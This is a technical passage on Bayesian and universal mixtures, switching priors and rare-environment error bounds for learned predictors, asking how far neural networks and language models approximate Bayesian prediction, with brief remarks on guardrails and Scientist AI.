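The prior-weight requirement is the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy as in the table of four models. In a universal mixture, W(r) is at least 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest model within divergence r². That length, converted to nats, must therefore not be much larger than n·r_n². The covering requirement limits the number of false hypotheses that could fit the data by chance. Anirban Bhattacharya, Debdeep Pati and Yun Yang showed in 2019 that a tempered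 posterior needs only the prior-weight requirement.

The resulting rates can be very slow. For distributions of one variable with a limited slope, the best possible worst-case value of r_n² shrinks like n^(−2/3), so reducing it a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With d variables, the rate is n^(−2/(d+2)), so the same reduction takes 10^12 times as much data when d = 10. Only stronger assumptions about the world can improve these rates.

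### Switching too late

Bayesian averaging can also be slower than necessary, even with sensible priors. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) call the cause the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. They used two models to predict Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. In the simpler model, each character depends only on the character before it, while in the richer model it depends on the previous two. The richer model has many more probabilities to estimate, so it predicts worse at first.

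The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model predicted better from then on, but posterior odds depend on the entire record, and at that point they were about 2^40,000 to 1 against the richer model. The average therefore kept following the simpler model for about another 210,000 characters, until the richer model had made up the whole deficit at about character 310,000.

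The remedy is to put the prior on strategies for switching between models. For example, one strategy uses the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the richer one afterwards. Van Erven and colleagues suggest a prior that gives a switch at time t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). If half of the total weight goes to never switching and a quarter to switching once, this strategy has a weight of about 2^−39. The switching mixture therefore loses at most about 39 bits more than the strategy, and it avoids a loss of about 40,000 bits.

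With the same prior, the switching mixture's loss never exceeds the ordinary average's by more than 1 bit. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the method to combine classifiers because larger models often need more data before they perform well.

The delay can recur many times in a rich class. For example, a statistician estimating a smooth distribution with a histogram should use more bins as the data grow, and each increase can cause another delay. Van Erven and colleagues prove that switching achieves the best possible rate for this problem, with a total extra loss that grows like n^(1/3). Earlier theory and their own experiments suggest that ordinary averaging is slower by a factor of about (log n)^(2/3), but they have not proved this.

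Some Bayesians responded that the example was "garbage in, garbage out". Nobody believes that either model generated Wilde's text, and the ordinary average assigned a probability of at most 2^−40,000 to losing to the switching mixture by 40,000 bits. These Bayesians think the statistician should find better models and average those in the usual way. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models would help, but reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people have to work with wrong models all the time.

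The universal mixture handles this better because it contains the switching mixture, which is itself a computable predictor. Its loss exceeds that predictor's by at most the length of the predictor's program. Richness helps because the class includes strategies for using models as well as the models themselves. The designer of a usable mixture has to add those strategies deliberately, and the method of van Erven and colleagues doesn't cover cases where the number of models grows exponentially with the data. Choosing among all subsets of 50 variables, for instance, involves about 10^15 models, each with its own weight to update.

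Switching also can't remove the delay that comes from complexity. The 100,000-bit model in the earlier table takes about 63 million observations to overtake the 10,000-bit one, although it predicts better from the first step and so has no early losses to recover. Its weight is low because an enormous number of other programs have the same length, and only evidence, or prior knowledge built into the weights, can distinguish it from them.

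## Whether neural networks inherit the mixture's guarantees

The rich learners that people build in practice are neural networks, and researchers use the term "neural posterior" for two things. One is a probability distribution over a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers on its connections, with each setting of the parameters counting as a hypothesis. The other is a single network with fixed parameters, trained to give the same forecasts as a mixture. Scientist AI relies on this second kind, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computing power limits how closely it can approximate the posterior.

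If either version were exact, it would have all the guarantees of the mixture it represents. But real networks only approximate a mixture, and that mixture may give the truth very little weight.

### How training on many tasks produces a mixture

A trainer picks one of the two coins from the start with probability equal to its prior weight, which is 0.9 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The trainer flips the coin many times and trains a network to predict each flip from the ones before it, without ever giving the network the coin's identity.

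In a million such sequences, about 900,000 come from the fair coin, and 112,500 of those begin with three heads. Another 100,000 come from the bent coin, and 51,200 of those begin with three heads. Of these 163,700 sequences, 97,210, or about 59%, continue with a fourth head. The forecast with the lowest log loss is therefore 0.59, which is also what Bayes' rule gave.

The same thing happens with any collection of tasks. If the trainer draws task ν with probability w(ν), a training sequence x appears with probability Σ w(ν) · ν(x), which is the mixture ξ(x). The average log loss of a predictor ρ on these sequences is

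E[−log₂ ρ(x)] = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

H(ξ) is the mixture's own loss, and D(ξ‖ρ) is the KL divergence, which is zero only if ρ gives the same forecasts as ξ. Minimizing log loss therefore pushes the network towards the mixture in which each task's prior weight is its frequency in training. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network adapts to a new sequence only through its internal response to the part it has already processed, which is called in-context learning.

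*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument and the evidence for it. The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters. Both assumptions seem to hold on small problems. In one experiment, a coin's bias jumped at hidden times, and the trained networks' total loss over 256 flips came within roughly 0.01 nats of the exact Bayesian algorithm's. The networks also acquired that algorithm's prior. The networks and the algorithm both did worse than they could have when the jumps followed a different distribution from the one in training.

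### Networks trained on random programs

If the tasks are random programs, the target is the universal mixture, M. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. Running one random program on a universal machine draws a sample from M and is much easier than calculating M's forecasts.

Some programs never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each program's length, running time and output. They proved that the target approaches M as the limits rise. Their machine had seven instructions, for moving along a memory tape, changing the values on it, looping and printing. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols.

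Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers drew programs from a distribution that made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that the mixture stays universal under mild conditions, mainly that the distribution is computable and gives every finite program a positive probability. A designer can therefore favor programs that resemble human problems without excluding any others.

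The researchers trained several types of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. Each network saw 64 million sequences. Nobody can calculate M's loss, so the researchers compared the networks' losses with an upper limit on it, based on the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. Every network's average loss was below this limit, although no network had access to the program. But M's loss is also below the limit, possibly far below, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to M.

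A more informative test compared the networks with the exact mixture, calculated by an algorithm called context tree weighting. Each bit in the data depended on a varying number of earlier bits. After training on such data, the largest Transformer and LSTM matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On 1,024 bits, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, while Genewein and colleagues report that the exact algorithm had no trouble. They suspect that the way Transformers encode each symbol's position caused the failure. The mixture's bound on total error holds at every length, but the Transformers lost this guarantee on sequences four times as long as those in training.

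The networks trained on random programs also did better than guessing on some other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but the Transformers' gain in accuracy was small.

It isn't obvious why these networks should do well on long programs. With seven equally likely instructions, there are about 40 million programs of nine instructions, so 64 million samples would include each one once or twice on average. A particular program of 15 instructions would have about a 1 in 74,000 chance of appearing. The biased sampling changes these figures but not how quickly the number of programs grows with length. A network that predicts a longer program's output well must therefore be generalizing from other programs. The mixture theorem doesn't cover this generalization, because it assumes that the network already matches the mixture everywhere.

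If training runs each program for only 1,000 steps, a program that needs a million steps to print its first symbol contributes nothing. The trained network is computable, so by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences it can never learn to predict.

A network can still approximate a long computation that it doesn't carry out. Genewein and colleagues describe a Transformer trained on position evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. The largest version solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. This result is encouraging for designs like Scientist AI, which have to approximate the predictions of models they can't simulate. But a 4.6% failure rate is large if the failures include the dangerous cases.

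### Small errors on average and large errors in rare environments

Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss in an environment μ into three parts: the unavoidable loss from μ's randomness, the mixture's extra loss from not having μ's probabilities in advance, and the network's extra loss from predicting differently from the mixture. They write the third part as the divergence D(M‖ρ), which is an average over data from the mixture, but the three parts add up exactly only if that average is over data from μ. Training can make the average over the mixture's data small while the average over μ's data stays large.

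Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng work out how large it can get in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They suppose that a learned predictor ρ is within η bits of a mixture, meaning that D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. For any environment μ of prior weight w, they prove that

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 · (log₂ (1/w) + η/w).

The first term is the usual one that comes from not knowing μ in advance. The second comes from approximation error, and it is larger for rare environments because they have little weight in the average.

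Suppose η is 0.01 bits, which would be an excellent result for a whole sequence, and w is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. The limit on total error is then about 11,500, compared with 14 for the exact mixture.

### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng construct a predictor that performs almost as badly as this bound allows, which shows that the bound cannot be lowered much.

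Let μ be an environment that always outputs one particular sequence, which begins with a string y. Suppose the mixture gives y a probability of 2^−20, about the same as μ's prior weight. The predictor ρ copies the mixture except after y, where it gives each outcome a probability of 50% for the next 10,485 symbols of μ's sequence.

These changes add little to the expected log loss under the mixture. The mixture produces the string y, and so reaches any of the changed forecasts, with probability at most 2^−20. Replacing a forecast with 50% adds at most one bit of log loss, so all the changes together add at most 10,485 × 2^−20 in expectation, or just under 0.01 bits. But μ always produces y, so each changed forecast adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

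The predictor stops predicting well once the string y appears. A tester who samples sequences from the mixture would need about a million of them to see y once. The proof shows only that a low average loss can't rule out such a predictor, and it doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce one.

For this to work, y has to be about as rare as μ. Li and Teng prove that the universal mixture has infinitely many such cases. Their strings consist of m ones, a zero, and m further bits with no pattern that a short program could exploit, after which the environment prints only zeros. An approximation to the universal mixture can therefore have a total error proportional to η · 2^K(μ), whereas the exact mixture's bound is proportional to K(μ). Each extra bit in the true program adds a constant to the exact mixture's bound but doubles the possible total error from approximation.

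### Why the average still looks good

But Li and Teng prove that if the environments occur as often as their prior weights imply, the approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the average total error, which is less than 0.007 in the example. The proof uses the fact that the mixture's forecast is the posterior average of the environments' forecasts. The average squared distance from any forecast to the environments' forecasts equals their spread around their average plus the squared distance from that forecast to the average. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore adds only the squared distance between their forecasts.

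The password example is consistent with this, since an error of 5,240 in an environment of weight 2^−20 adds only 0.005 to the average. The error would barely change the score on a benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to their frequency in training. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and badly on some rare tasks, but they don't test the explanation on any model.

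Users rarely present tasks in the same proportions as the training data. Li and Teng therefore let the prior change from w to w′, as long as no task becomes more than C times as common. Relative to the ideal mixture for the new proportions, the average excess error is at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))².

With η = 0.01, this gives:

| Largest increase in any task's frequency (C) | Limit on the average excess squared error |
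|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.007 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 130 |
| 2^20 | 7,900 |

In the last row, every user presents the same environment of weight 2^−20. This gives a tighter limit than the 11,500 above, and the password predictor's 5,240 is not far below the new limit.

The old argument that the choice of universal machine hardly matters also does not carry over to a learned predictor. For the exact mixture, switching to a machine with a c-bit interpreter adds about c ln 2 to the bound on total error. For an approximation, the bound in Li and Teng's theorem contains a term of order 4^c · η. Hutter regarded a constant of 100 bits as reasonable, and 4^100 is about 10^60. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual increase in error may be much smaller.

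### Giving rare tasks more of the training

The obvious remedy is to train more on the rare tasks that matter. If a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data and η is again 0.01, the limit on the family's average excess error is about 7,600. Increasing the family's share to 1% lowers that limit to about 9. The limit for all the other tasks rises only from 0.007 to about 0.03, because they still make up 99% of the data.

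This is a very good trade if the trainer can keep η at 0.01 on the new data. It supports the common practice of collecting or generating extra examples of important tasks. But the trainer has to know which tasks are important. A danger nobody has thought of gets no extra training, and its low frequency makes the original limit very weak.

Li and Teng describe two other remedies. A trainer who can sort the training tasks into categories can minimize the worst category's excess loss instead of the average. The trainer can also penalize the square or a higher power of each sequence's log loss, which gives a few terrible forecasts much more weight. With squares, the approximation term grows like √(η/w), but η then measures excess squared loss, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

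They also prove that, for networks trained on a finite number of sequences, the error from limited data eventually shrinks exponentially. The rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 256 coin flips, that probability is at most 2^−256, so this part of the result gives no guarantee until the number of training sequences reaches roughly 2^500.

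The paper is a preprint, and its authors say they used AI tools for "developing and drafting all proofs", which they then checked and revised. The two results that matter most here are easy to verify independently, because the rare-prefix construction needs only the arithmetic above and the result about averages follows from a standard identity for squared errors.

### Capacity and prior weight

The other kind of neural posterior is a distribution over parameters. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but this means only that some setting of the parameters would work, not that the posterior has the truth in its class. The guarantees depend on the prior weight of a function, which is the total prior probability of all the settings that compute it, or nearly compute it.

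An artificial neuron with 50 inputs, each +1 or −1, can multiply each input by a coefficient, add up the results and a constant, and output "yes" if the total is positive. Such a neuron has the capacity to compute the function that outputs "yes" only when all 50 inputs are +1, because it does so when every coefficient is 1 and the constant is −49.

The usual prior draws every parameter independently from a bell curve around zero. The neuron computes the function only if all 50 coefficients are positive, because changing any one input to −1 has to lower the total. That alone has probability 2^−50. The constant must also nearly cancel the sum of the coefficients, which would typically be about 40, but the constant is usually between −2 and 2. The prior weight is therefore far below 2^−50.

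A program for the same function is one short line, and it hardly gets longer with a million inputs. The universal prior would still give the function substantial weight, while the neuron's prior would give it less than 2^−1,000,000. A deeper network might compute the function in some more probable way, but its capacity doesn't ensure this.

Bigger networks seem to favor simple functions in general, and Grau-Moya and colleagues regard this as convenient for approximating the universal mixture. Chris Mingard and colleagues published the most detailed evidence in 2025, using the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. With random parameters, a network computes functions with short descriptions much more often than complicated ones. This preference is strong enough to offset the exponentially larger number of complicated functions. When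 the scale of the random parameters is large, the preference weakens and the networks generalize worse.

Neural networks do have a bias toward simplicity, but it comes from the architecture and the scale of the parameters, and what is simple for a network isn't always simple for a programmer. A network with a fixed number of layers also can't carry out a computation with an unlimited number of steps.

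For a realistic image classifier, the usual prior can imply very odd beliefs. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew random parameters from this prior for a standard 20-layer network. A typical draw put almost all the images in a data set into the same few classes, whatever they showed. A Bayesian who uses this prior is in effect fairly confident that nearly all the images belong to just a few classes.

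### What the exact posterior over parameters does

Nobody can calculate the posterior over a large network's parameters exactly, so it was hard to tell whether poor results came from the posterior or from the approximation. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues settled the question for a small image classifier by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior if run long enough. The run used 512 specialized chips and took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training.

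The averaged forecasts beat those from both ordinary training and ensembles of separately trained networks. This is good evidence that Bayesian averaging over parameters improves forecasts when the new images resemble the training images, at least for a network small enough to sample.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, and that a "cold" posterior, raised to a power above 1, did much better. With a power of 10, every observation counts ten times. The tempered posterior that repaired misspecified regression does the opposite and makes each observation count for less. In their run, Izmailov and colleagues found little sign that a cold posterior helped once they stopped adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

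Laurence Aitchison gave another explanation in 2020. Suppose an image enters a data set only if three people independently agree on its label. The probability of that label is then the cube of the probability that one person would choose it, so the right posterior counts the label three times. On this view, a cold posterior partly corrects a false assumption about how people collected the data.

Izmailov and colleagues then tested the same kind of classifier on images that differed from the training data. The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network with the most probable parameters on ordinary test images, but 25 points less accurate on pixelated versions of them.

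Their explanation involves parameters that the training data did not constrain. Suppose that 100 pixels at the edge of every training image are black, with value 0. The coefficients on these pixels have no effect on the network's outputs for the training images, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Now suppose the network gives the right answer a score of 3, which means a probability of 95%, and a camera fault sets all 100 pixels to 1. If each coefficient has a standard deviation of 1, together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to the score. Averaged over the posterior, the probability of the right answer falls to about 62%.

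In the most probable setting, all these coefficients are zero, so its forecast stays at 95%. The Bayesian average still favors the right answer in this one-layer example, but in a deep network the random amounts pass through further layers and can change the answer too.

As with the unopened valve, the data can't distinguish between hypotheses that differ only in how they respond to edge pixels that never varied in training. Under the prior, these hypotheses give very different predictions for images from a faulty camera. The posterior is correct given this prior, but the prior makes arbitrary responses to edge pixels typical. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that shrinks the coefficients on inputs that never varied in training. This helps, but only because someone had already diagnosed the problem.

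Sampling has become faster since then. Emanuel Sommer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a new method was up to ten times faster than a leading alternative, with forecasts at least as good. But they said sampling still takes much longer than ordinary training, even for small networks.

### Whether language models update like Bayesians

Language models train on text from a great many sources, so by the argument about tasks, they should behave roughly like a mixture over those sources. Coin flips are a convenient test of this because the right answer is easy to calculate.

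Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Telling a model that the coin was biased often made little difference, and models not trained to follow instructions kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Examples worked better, with three flips in the prompt improving the forecasts considerably, but even 100 flips didn't make them fully match the coin's bias. Larger models in one family were no better at learning from the flips than smaller ones.

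In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. Laplace's rule would end with a forecast near 50% heads, because it weights all flips equally. The models' forecasts fitted a rule that gives older flips less weight. If each flip's weight falls by 5% with every new flip, for example, the final forecast is about 29%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way over a shortened time horizon, and that their errors come mainly from bad priors.

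Discounting older flips is wrong for a coin with a fixed bias but sensible for one whose bias can change, as this coin's did. A mixture that includes such coins would also give recent flips more weight. So the result is evidence against a Bayesian with Laplace's class, but not against one with a richer class.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast shouldn't change on average when the Bayesian imagines further data. Take Laplace's rule after 7 heads and 3 tails, where the probability of heads is 8/12, or two thirds. If the next flip is heads, the probability rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, it falls to 8/13. The average is

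2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

Falck and colleagues let language models generate further data and checked whether their forecasts drifted. They report that the forecasts held steady over short stretches but drifted over longer ones, in models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They call the drift an introspective hallucination, because the model's forecasts change on average although it has no new information. Their example is a drug company that uses a model to fill in the missing patients of a clinical trial. The model's answer could depend on the order of the patients, which is irrelevant in a trial.

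Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so these violations measure how far real networks are from that ideal. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means the guarantee does not cover the models people use.

The test also assumes that the model ought to treat the data as having no order. A mixture that gives some weight to strict alternation would fail it, because it expects the next flip and the one after it to differ. The discounting rule passes even though the order of the flips affects its forecasts. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is a serious problem for a clinical trial, but we can't tell from the drift alone whether the model fails at Bayesian updating or has a prior that includes trends.

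The models in both studies are old. A newer comparison, *BayesBench* (2026), showed models 100 flips, one at a time, from coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The forecasts for the three coins moved apart as the flips accumulated, and did so more clearly in larger models. But the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts often moved much too close to 0 or 100%.

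Overconfidence like this can make a forecast worse than simply saying 50%. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a 99% forecast of heads loses about 1.7 bits per flip on average, while a 50% forecast loses 1 bit. The overconfidence may be partly due to the question, because the test asked each model to predict the next flip and used the probability it gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the bias. The best single prediction for this coin is always heads, so a model that gave that answer would look overconfident even if it could estimate the bias well.

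### Compression and the prior behind it

Coin flips involve a tiny class of hypotheses, and nobody can compare a language model with an exact mixture over everything in its training data. Compression gives indirect evidence, because a predictor with low log loss can be used to compress data into few bits. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, a format designed for images. A Transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed text to 17% but made the image data more than twice as large.

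(These figures leave out the size of the model itself. If it counts, Chinchilla's compressed images take up about 140 times as much space as the originals.)

The large model clearly picked up patterns that are useful beyond text. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights hypotheses by program length. For example, the universal mixture soon learns to predict the binary digits of π. A compressor that relies on uneven frequencies and repeated strings can't shorten those digits, but it may compress ordinary files very well. Low average loss is therefore poor evidence that a language model has a universal prior, though the objection doesn't show that it lacks one.

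### Forecasts that depend on the predictor's own actions

Using a trained predictor to choose or check actions introduces an error that better approximation wouldn't fix. Suppose the training data record experts who can see which of two doors is dangerous and always open the other. Each door is dangerous half the time, so a network that imitates the experts opens the left door half the time. If it treats its own choice of the left door as one more observation, it will predict that the left door is safe, because no expert in the data opened a dangerous door. But the network had no information about which door was dangerous when it chose, so the true risk is still 50%.

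Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. An exact mixture trained on the same records would make the same mistake, since it would correctly estimate how often experts who opened the left door came to harm. The remedy they describe is to update only on how the world responds to an action, never on the choice of action. Pedro Ortega has extended the universal mixture in this way and proved a bound for it, but nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice. A guardrail has the same problem if it estimates the risk of an agent's action from records of people who had good reasons for taking it.
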